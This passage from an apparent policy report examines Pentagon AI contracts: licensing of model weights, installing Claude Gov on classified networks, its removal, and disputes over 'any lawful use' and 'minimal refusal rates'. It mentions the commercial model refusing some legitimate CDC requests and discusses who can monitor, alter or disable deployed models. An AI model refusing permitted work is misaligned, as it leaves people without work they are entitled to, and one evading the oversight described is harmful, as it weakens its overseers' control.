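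Because this work is secret, employees need security clearances to do it. Trope notes that a clearance can take more than a year and that Anthropic already had one for top secret work. A new supplier may therefore have to agree on the rights and uses of its product before it can learn enough about the intended missions to negotiate sensible terms.

### Amendments and missing pages

The Pentagon expanded the project over time. New versions of the agreements list additional deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In the 27 February amendment with OpenAI, a section called "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but in September 2026 it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, which may contain one.

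It is also unclear which text binds OpenAI. One released version, numbered P00003, lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, which both parties signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same number. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase about refusals and that the signed agreement does not contain the phrase.

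The Intercept's request had excluded drafts, and none of the released papers carries a draft mark. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the disputed version was the signed one. A few hours later he told Biddle to disregard this, and after some days he said the version was not final. He promised the correct document but gave no date. His first answer supports The Intercept's reading, but the reversal makes it weak evidence of what OpenAI signed. The 27 February version has the same heading about Mission Models above a fully redacted text. This suggests that a special military model remained part of the deal, whatever the two sides agreed about refusals.

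Even that version may not be the latest. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed in early March, after public criticism, to add protections against domestic surveillance, but they had not formally signed the new wording at the time.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a description of a targeting tool could help an enemy avoid it. The case for hiding the whole oversight section is weaker, because Congress and the public could learn who reviews the system and how often without learning what it does. The government would have reason to redact monitoring details that might show an intruder how to evade it, but probably not every line.

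### Rights in data and software

When the Pentagon pays a company to develop something, the company usually keeps ownership and the government gets a licence. The breadth of the licence depends mainly on who paid for the development. The standard rules distinguish software from technical data (recorded information such as drawings and manuals).

| Category | When it usually applies | What the government may do |
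|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use, change and publish the material, and let anyone else do the same |
| Government purpose rights | The government and the company shared the cost | Use it for any government work and share it with other contractors for that work; the rights usually become unlimited after five years |
| Limited rights (technical data) | The company paid | Use it inside the government, with few exceptions for outsiders |
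| Restricted rights (software) | The company paid | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups and make limited changes |
| Commercial licence (software) | The product is on sale to the public | Whatever the supplier's usual licence allows, unless it conflicts with federal law or the government's needs |

The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) is the official guide to these rights. *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition* says the department now expects officials on major programmes to plan for the rights they will need, from the first market research until the product's retirement. None of the categories applies automatically to an other transaction agreement. The parties can copy them, change them or write their own.

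Frontier models are commercial products funded by private investors, so the supplier's own licence is the natural starting point for an agreement. The supplier can include usage restrictions in that licence. OpenAI said in June 2025 that all military uses under its award had to comply with its usage policies, and Anthropic says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. The Pentagon is trying to override these restrictions with its "any lawful use" term.

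The old categories also fit AI awkwardly, because model weights are neither a program in the usual sense nor a manual. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a 15-page supplement to its guidebook for AI. The supplement classes weights as "model data", which it says determines whether officials can maintain a model, retrain it or change its behaviour. It also suggests that programmes may want to avoid dependence on one supplier, have other companies modify a system or move it to another platform. Trope counted nine references to retraining but found nothing on whether the supplier, the Pentagon or another contractor would do it, which he thinks is the most important question.

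The Pentagon has run into trouble over missing rights before. In 2006 Congress's auditors reported that the Air Force wanted to maintain part of its C-17 transport fleet itself but lacked the technical data, which some suppliers refused to provide. The auditors advised the Pentagon to secure such rights early, when it had the most leverage. This is harder with AI because developers have usually finished a frontier model, without Pentagon funding, before the Pentagon starts to negotiate, whereas it can bargain over a new aircraft before anyone has designed it.

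### Who keeps a model trained on military data

If a company trains a copy of its model on the Pentagon's intelligence reports, the new weights combine what the model learned from the reports with what it had learned before, and nobody can cleanly separate the two. Some training methods instead store the changes in a small extra file. The government could own that file but couldn't use it without the company's base model. In both cases, the Pentagon would need a lasting licence for the base model, and the company would need secure storage for any copy it kept of the new weights or the file.

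The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the CDAO to make the models and data from its lead projects available to other projects in the department, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). If a licence covered only one project or office, the Pentagon would have to go back to the supplier each time it wanted to use a model in another. If it bought only a service on the company's servers, it could make little use of a legal right to retrain the model unless the contract also gave it access to the weights.

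The contract passages that The Intercept quotes leave these points open:

- who keeps the new weights when the agreement ends
- whether the Pentagon may continue to train them or give them to another contractor
- whether the company may train its commercial models on military data
- whether the company has to keep supplying its model during a dispute
- whether a successful prototype would lead to a production award, and on what terms.

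Some of these answers may be in the redacted pages. Secrecy rules would in any case keep a company from putting classified reports into a model it sells to the public. Whether it can train such a model on unclassified data depends on the contract. Under the agreements, military experience is expected to improve the models, but a company can learn a lot without training on military records. If its model keeps misreading maintenance logs, for instance, its engineers can write similar logs and train the next commercial model on those. A ban on training with military data would not stop this, and the Pentagon may not want to stop it, because it would also benefit from a better commercial model.

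### How much the money matters

At its ceiling, each award is worth $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. That is a small amount for the companies involved:

| Company and date | Annualised revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $10 billion | 1% |
| OpenAI, 2025 as later reported | $20 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1% |
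| Anthropic, March 2026 | $19 billion | 0.5% |

Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of sales projected over a year. The Express Tribune reported OpenAI's figure for June 2025, the month its agreement began. According to Poulson, the Anthropic figures come from an investor cited by the Financial Times. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so a full award would have added about 0.025 per cent. The award could have mattered more to xAI, which had much lower sales than the others. All these shares assume the Pentagon spends up to the ceiling. The $2 million on record for OpenAI is about $1 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of $20 billion.

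Traditional arms makers depend far more on the Pentagon. Lockheed Martin had sales of about $71 billion in 2024, of which 65 per cent came from the Pentagon and 73 per cent from the US government as a whole. For OpenAI to depend on the Pentagon to the same degree in 2025, the department would have had to pay it about $13 billion, or 130 times the annual value of its award at the ceiling. Palantir, the data company through which the Pentagon also used Claude, falls in between, with slightly more than half of its 2024 revenue from governments.

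These figures help explain why Anthropic was financially able to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Its revenue more than doubled in the months around the break, and Poulson concluded in March 2026 that the dispute had not hurt it financially. It was too early to tell, because the government had only just declared the company a supply-chain risk and other customers had little time to react. The Pentagon could also threaten that designation no matter how little it had spent with the company.

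AI companies also want more from the government than immediate revenue. From October 2026 to the end of 2028, OpenAI is waiving its usual monthly licence fee of $15 per user for eligible public bodies and charging them half the normal price for usage. It presumably expects larger sales later, or the influence and reputation that come with government work. A company with such hopes may accept terms that it would reject if $100 million a year were all it stood to gain.

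The Pentagon's greatest leverage in its contracts comes from having several suppliers. After Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon quickly reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, so no single company could deny it frontier AI. But if all the suppliers insisted on the same restriction, the Pentagon would have to accept it, use a weaker model or force a company to comply, because its spending would be too small to change their minds.

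## Getting commercial models onto classified networks

After the Pentagon signs an agreement, someone has to install the model on a network that the model's developer cannot access. Claude is the clearest example of how this works, because the lawsuits over Anthropic's exclusion made much of the technical detail public. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*.

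### A version for national security users

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through the data company Palantir in November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. In March 2025 the Pentagon moved to Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic makes for national security customers.

Claude Gov has lighter safeguards than the commercial version. Its monitor gives each request a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

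A separate version is useful because the commercial model can refuse requests from government staff. In 2025, it refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model suit the agency's work.

Until it delivers a model, Anthropic holds the only weights, runs its own tests and can change or withdraw the model as it likes.

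### The cloud host and security approval

A frontier model needs many specialised chips, so a supplier needs a host with approved data centres to reach classified users. According to Scientific American, Claude first ran on a Palantir platform approved for data up to secret, which by public accounts made it the first large language model inside classified systems. The Pentagon also buys secure computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so it can add models to clouds it already uses, according to TechSpot.

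Anthropic also needed a top secret facility clearance, which a company must have to support classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets defence contractors, took 18 months to grant it. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the government's central purchasing agency authorised Claude for impact levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified work. By then Claude had been available on Palantir's secret-level platform for about half a year. This suggests that a new supplier can avoid much of the wait by using a host that has its own approval.

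The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test each new model. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to feedback and requests. The Pentagon can reject a model at this point, and Anthropic can offer a revised one.

### On the closed network

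The Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPRNet, connects to the internet. Its classified network, SIPRNet, and its top secret network, JWICS, do not, as IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* explains. To install a model on a closed network, the host copies the weights onto machines inside it. Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and has no further part in the installation.

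From then on, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. In March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported.

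The government did not dispute in court that Anthropic cannot see requests to Claude Gov, though the commentator thezvi wrote that the company's engineers could monitor them. Engineers with clearances who work beside military users may see some requests on a screen.

Anthropic therefore loses most of what it would learn from an ordinary customer. It can spot a pattern of misuse on its public service and close the account, but on a closed network it cannot tell which tasks Claude performs, how often Claude makes mistakes or whether users keep to the usage policy unless somebody inside tells it. Asking can also cause trouble. An Anthropic executive once asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, and Michael counted this against the company in his memo. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had confirmed before the Pentagon excluded the company that it had no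 objection to that use.

### Claude inside Maven

Many users reached Claude through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Analysts use Maven to find and sort material such as satellite images and drone footage. They fed this data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible military targets, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report on MyJoyOnline. Officials also used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

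Maven contains many stored prompts and workflows (sequences of steps the software runs for the user). Palantir built some of them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). An analyst who starts such a workflow may never write to Claude directly, because Maven can compose the request and arrange the answer.

This gives Palantir some influence that Anthropic lacks. It can change the instructions that accompany a request or send the request to a different model, as far as its contract allows. Its cleared staff may also be able to see requests that Anthropic cannot.

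### Replacing an old version

An installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot send it small updates like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon have to test before it replaces the old one. Although Anthropic cannot alter the installed model, it keeps some influence over the system's future because it trains the next model and can decline to supply it.

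The federal appeals court in Washington relied on this influence when it upheld one of the designations against Anthropic. It considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The Pentagon's best argument is that nobody can confirm by reading a model's weights that it has no hidden behaviour, and tests cover only the situations testers think of. But this is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in this respect than the others.

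| Stage | Who holds the weights | Who can see the requests | Who can change the model or switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | Anthropic and its cloud partners | The customer and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Gov before delivery | Anthropic | Anthropic's testers | Anthropic |
| Approval tests | Anthropic; the host or the Pentagon has a copy | The host's and the Pentagon's testers | Anthropic can revise the model; the Pentagon can reject it |
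| Closed network | Anthropic keeps the original; a copy runs inside | Users and the system's operators | The Pentagon and its contractors can remove the copy |
| Use through Maven | As above | Analysts, and possibly Palantir's staff | The Pentagon or Palantir can switch to another model |
| New version | Anthropic, until it delivers the model | Testers first, then users | Anthropic trains it; the Pentagon decides whether to install it |

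The licence may forbid the Pentagon to retrain the copy on its network, and the host may keep the files out of users' reach.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its level 6 and level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX was on the list because it had absorbed xAI, the maker of Grok. Oracle joined a few hours after the Pentagon announced the other seven.

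The announcement came at an early stage. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what, if anything, it was paying. In July the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) criticised how little the department had told Congress and the public about its use of the tools.

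The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", a dependence on one supplier that is hard to replace. Michael said on the day of the announcement that relying on any one partner was irresponsible, and that the department had learned this from a partner that "didn't really want to work with us". In September he added a reason unrelated to Anthropic's terms. The leading model can change every month or even every week, he said, so a department with only one supplier may end up with a model that has fallen behind.

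However, the eight companies supply different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply closed frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle serve mainly as hosts, though they also build models. Nvidia offers its open Nemotron models, and TechSpot reported that Reflection had not yet released a model. For the hardest tasks, the Pentagon had perhaps three suppliers to choose from, which is still a large improvement on one.

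Open models give the Pentagon a different kind of security, because it can inspect and modify them and the supplier cannot take back a copy that the Pentagon already holds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that this openness makes AI safer. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the Pentagon still benefits in practice if an open model is good enough for the task.

The Pentagon can also come to depend more on the software around a model than on the model itself. If most analysts use every model through Palantir's Maven, the Pentagon may find it easier to replace OpenAI or Google than Palantir.

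### GenAI.mil

Most of the Pentagon's AI users do not work with classified data. They use the GenAI.mil portal. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, said the department also wanted to bring the portal to levels 6 and 7, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months, to May, and they entered "tens of millions" of prompts. That is between 8 and 76 prompts per person, or roughly 2 to 15 a month, so the average user did not yet rely on it every day. Use had grown by September, if the head of the AI office was right that up to two million people were using it each week.

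Officials quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) had mixed views. One used the portal for everything he could and refused to look at his team's work unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and said they could do as much there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems.

That official complained mostly about the software around the model. He said GenAI.mil had no interface for connecting it to other programs, did not work inside his email, and did not let him build agents. The Pentagon says users have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal. Both may be right if access varies between offices, or if the official and the Pentagon define "agent" differently. One person's estimate is weak evidence about GenAI.mil as a whole, but it shows how staff can end up with a poor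 tool even when their department has bought a strong model.

### What a delay costs

Newer suppliers say the Pentagon now takes less than three months to bring a model onto secret and top secret systems, down from 18 months or longer, according to a Reuters report that Republic World published. One way to estimate the benefit of this faster process is to look at the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that this length doubles about every four months.

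At that rate, an 18-month delay covers four and a half doublings, which puts the model behind by a factor of 2^(18/4), or about 23. After a three-month delay, the factor is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. If the newest models can complete a task that takes a person 16 hours, a typical model from 18 months earlier could complete one that takes a person about 42 minutes, and a model from three months earlier could complete one that takes about nine and a half hours.

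The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Three-month delay | 12-month delay | 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times behind | 16 times | 64 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 6 times |

Fast approval helps only if the Pentagon also replaces its models often, because a model keeps ageing after it is installed. If the Pentagon takes three months to approve a model and then uses it for six, the model is nine months old when its successor arrives. At a rate of one doubling every four months, it is then nearly five times behind.

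The 18-month figure probably describes a supplier's first model, because Anthropic's company clearance alone took that long and a supplier does not need a new clearance for every release. The three-month figure comes from companies that benefit from the faster process. Approval also does not always mean that people can use the model. In the last week of February 2026, xAI became the second company approved for classified settings, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). In March, CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* still described Anthropic as the only company with models deployed on the Pentagon's classified systems.

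Being 23 times behind on this measure does not make a model 23 times less useful. Both the old model and the new one can probably summarise a short report for an analyst. The measure is based largely on programming and similar computer work, so it may be a poor guide to how well a model reads drone footage or plans supplies. It also counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds at a chosen rate, often 50 per cent, which would be far too low for picking targets. And it leaves out the connections to data and other programs that the GenAI.mil user missed.

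It also leaves out the benefits of waiting. The Pentagon may have saved time by cutting paperwork or by using hosts that already had approval, which would have few drawbacks. If it saved time by testing less, it gets newer models but knows less about how they fail.

### Removing Claude

On 27 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, as part of his decision to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In an early March memo, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days, by the start of September. CBS News reported that the affected systems included some for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

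Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant exceptions, and only for critical national security work with no workable alternative. An office that wanted an exception also had to submit a plan to limit the risk.

Within days of the blacklisting, ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures were replacing Claude in their defence work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The change met more resistance inside the Pentagon. Military Times reported in March that some users were stalling and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute was over.

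One IT contractor called Claude the best model available and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff went back to searching large data sets by hand in Excel. Developers were frustrated to lose Claude Code, although one senior official thought they should not have depended on a single tool.

Joe Saunders, who runs RunSafe Security, told Military Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, but Michael expected to meet the six-month deadline without major disruption.

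On 10 September, after the deadline had passed, Michael said that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. He also said that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier, and that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

People who had worked with the Pentagon on AI, however, told the BBC that Claude was still widely used in late September for research, intelligence and military operations against Iran. Several said it was embedded in Maven. On 5 October, the Pentagon replied to the BBC's questions that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". It told MeriTalk the same, as reported in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. If the Pentagon's statement is accurate, the removal took a little over seven months and finished more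 than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline.

Michael's claim about Maven is hard to reconcile with what the BBC's sources said. He may have meant that Palantir had changed the standard workflows while some users kept access to Claude, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Michael had a reason to present the move as a success, and some of the BBC's anonymous sources may have preferred Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these products are not "plug and play".

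The Pentagon still finished in much less time than Saunders had estimated for replacing a single system. Faster approvals and its existing agreements with other suppliers may explain part of this. Staff could also keep using Claude while they prepared the alternatives, because Anthropic could not switch off the installed copies. Amodei had offered to help with the transition if the Pentagon decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

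Michael's later comments leave it unclear whether all use has stopped. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker, he replied that it was not using Claude for war or supply-chain activities, or for the things that Anthropic refuses to do. This does not rule out other uses, such as finding software flaws with Anthropic's Mythos model, which he has treated as a separate matter since May.

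Unofficial use is harder to rule out. In October, WIRED reported that a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code account to a system on the Pentagon's unclassified network for about two months. Accenture said an independent investigation had found no merit in the allegations.

Users who hoped to return to Claude have no date for doing so. On 18 November, the administration urged the full appeals court in Washington to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

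## Who decides what the military may use a model for

Anthropic lost its place on the Pentagon's networks in a dispute over whether Claude could be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human involvement. The Pentagon said it wanted to do neither, but it would not let a supplier forbid them.

Three controls can stop the military from using a model for a particular purpose. Law and military policy bind the officials and soldiers who give the orders. A contract gives the supplier grounds to object. A refusal trained into the model takes effect when somebody types the request, even if the request is lawful.

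### The rules on autonomous weapons

No federal law bans weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The main rule is a Department of Defense policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in November 2012 and made its latest major revision in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review such a weapon before the department develops or deploys it, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attack.

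This standard is looser than a rule requiring a person to approve every strike. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then picks individual targets alone. The Pentagon often suggests that the standard is stricter. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department cites the directive to support its claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be current practice, but the directive does not require it.

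The directive also covers only weapons and excludes cyber operations. A language model that sorts drone footage and suggests targets is not obviously a weapon, even if the military fires a missile at one of those targets a minute later. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system too. This matters for frontier models because the Pentagon already uses them for target analysis through Maven.

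The department can change its own policy without asking Congress. The 2023 revision added a flowchart for officials and a working group but no major new limits, Breaking Defense reported. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year. The update was due by 3 September, so the rules may have changed since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Congress has mostly asked for information. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records a provision on notifying Congress when the department waives the directive.

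Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting guide without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter in which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it. According to the chapter, fast-moving wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

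### The rules on surveillance of Americans

Surveillance law depends heavily on how the government gets its information. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so investigators usually need a warrant to search a home or read private messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires an order from a special court before an agency wiretaps someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, limits what intelligence agencies may collect and keep about Americans. The Posse Comitatus Act keeps the armed forces out of ordinary policing unless Congress allows an exception.

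Buying data avoids many of these limits. Phone apps record where people go, and data brokers sell the records to advertisers and anyone else who pays. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long history of someone's movements from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought.

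Before AI, an agency with a billion location records needed analysts to interpret them, and the analysts' time limited how many people the agency could follow. A model can match the records with web browsing and personal contacts and write a profile of each person cheaply. The law treats buying the records much the same whether analysts or a model will process them. Trump's June memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which does not restrict lawful purchases.

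### The "any lawful use" term

In a January 2026 memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. In the same passage, he rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" and ordered tests of how objective a model is.

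Under this term, AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force (Defense One, 2026). The uses it permits also change with the law. If the Pentagon loosens its directive, the same contract allows more uses, and the supplier has no new chance to object.

In mid-February, the Pentagon was asking Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. A senior administration official told Axios that months of talks with Anthropic had stalled over the two uses it wanted to exclude, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He said the boundaries of both categories were unclear, so the Pentagon would have to negotiate over individual uses, and Claude might block a task without warning. But he admitted that the military would struggle to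 replace Claude quickly because the other companies were behind in specialised government work.

### From the Venezuela raid to the refusal

The dispute worsened after the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which the military reportedly used Claude through Palantir. According to the official, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had played a part, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon and had talked to partners only about routine technical matters.

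The two accounts may describe the same conversation, because a question an engineer considers routine can sound like a threat to an official who fears losing a tool.

Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met on 24 February but did not reach an agreement. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop its objections, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Officials said they might blacklist the company and use legal powers to make it hand over the technology if it refused. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote on 26 February that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He called the demand "a simple, common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from endangering operations and troops.

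The Pentagon had also sent new contract language. Anthropic said it "made virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Fortune (2026).

Amodei refused on Thursday 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers. He supported lawful foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence work, as well as partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove essential, but said current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to help improve their reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

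He objected to mass domestic surveillance on different grounds. Better models would probably strengthen this objection, because they would make it easier to profile whole populations. He argued that some of this surveillance, such as buying Americans' movement and browsing records, was legal only because the law had not kept up with AI.

Amodei added that Anthropic's Pentagon contracts had never included either use and that, as far as he knew, the exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The next day Hegseth began the exclusion that Anthropic later challenged in court.

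### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes three limits as "red lines". Two are close to Anthropic's exceptions, and the third covers high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. But the contract begins by allowing "all lawful purposes", and some of its limits depend on existing government rules.

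The weapons clause bars OpenAI's model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on these weapons calls for appropriate human judgment but does not require a person to control each strike, so the clause might not keep OpenAI's model out of a weapon that passes the Pentagon's review.

OpenAI relies on technical limits to close the gap. It supplies the model only through the cloud and does not install it on "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone. It says fully autonomous weapons would need the model on the device. That is true of a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio. But where a connection is available, a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon. OpenAI would then depend on its filters and security-cleared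 staff to detect this use.

The first version of the surveillance clause caused more trouble. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but existing law set the limits, so the clause did little about purchased data. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, conceded that the wording left legitimate questions about new kinds of legal surveillance. After widespread criticism, OpenAI published stronger language on 2 March. The model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" with data bought from commercial sellers.

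This wording addresses the gap Amodei had described four days earlier, and the Pentagon accepted it from a different company. However, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument. An agency that collects the records of a million Americans while searching for foreign agents can say it did not mean to monitor the Americans. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's confusing public statements that week had only raised more doubts about how far it would go for the government.

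OpenAI says a later change in the law would not weaken its limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The passages it published support this best for weapons testing, where they cite the directive dated 25 January 2023. They name the surveillance statutes but do not specify a version.

Less is public about Google and xAI. In February, Axios reported that both companies and OpenAI had agreed to lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified Pentagon work. An official said one of the three had accepted "all lawful purposes" for every setting, but did not name it. xAI is a reasonable guess because it was the next company after Anthropic that the Pentagon approved for classified use. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google employees asked their chief scientist for limits similar to Anthropic's. The Pentagon's May agreements with Google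 and xAI's owner, SpaceX, were for "lawful operational use".

| Company | General term | Known exceptions | Control after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own usage policy; refused "all lawful purposes" | Mass domestic surveillance; fully autonomous weapons | Refusals in the model; the company cannot see or block requests on closed networks |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Deliberate domestic surveillance, including with bought data; autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions where existing rules require a human | Filters that OpenAI says it runs and updates; staff with clearances |
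| Google | "Lawful operational use" | No contract wording published like OpenAI's | Not public |
| xAI (SpaceX) | "Lawful operational use" | No contract wording published like OpenAI's | Not public |

If OpenAI's description is right, it gave up more on paper than Anthropic did but kept more technical power. That power may be hard to keep. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A filter that OpenAI can tighten by itself seems to give it that ability. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, points out that agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. OpenAI still claimed to have its three limits in July, so either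 the Pentagon approves the filters or the two sides have not tested the question yet.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

A contract that permits a task is of little use if the model refuses it, which explains the request for "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed version of OpenAI's agreement that Biddle obtained. OpenAI calls the document an early draft, and the Pentagon also denies that the final agreement contains the phrase. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's research chief, told Biddle that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the signed contract.

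Nobody disputes that the Pentagon made the request, and OpenAI's own explanation depends on it. It is still unclear whether OpenAI accepted the request in early February, about three weeks before it announced that it would not supply models with "guardrails off" or without safety training.

Even if the phrase was in the signed agreement, it would not prove that OpenAI dropped its red lines. A developer could train a model to answer ordinary military questions about mines or air strikes but still refuse to profile Americans. That would greatly lower the refusal rate, because few military requests concern Americans. But a target for the rate alone does not specify which refusals to keep, so engineers who have to meet it may remove the rare, important ones along with the unnecessary ones.

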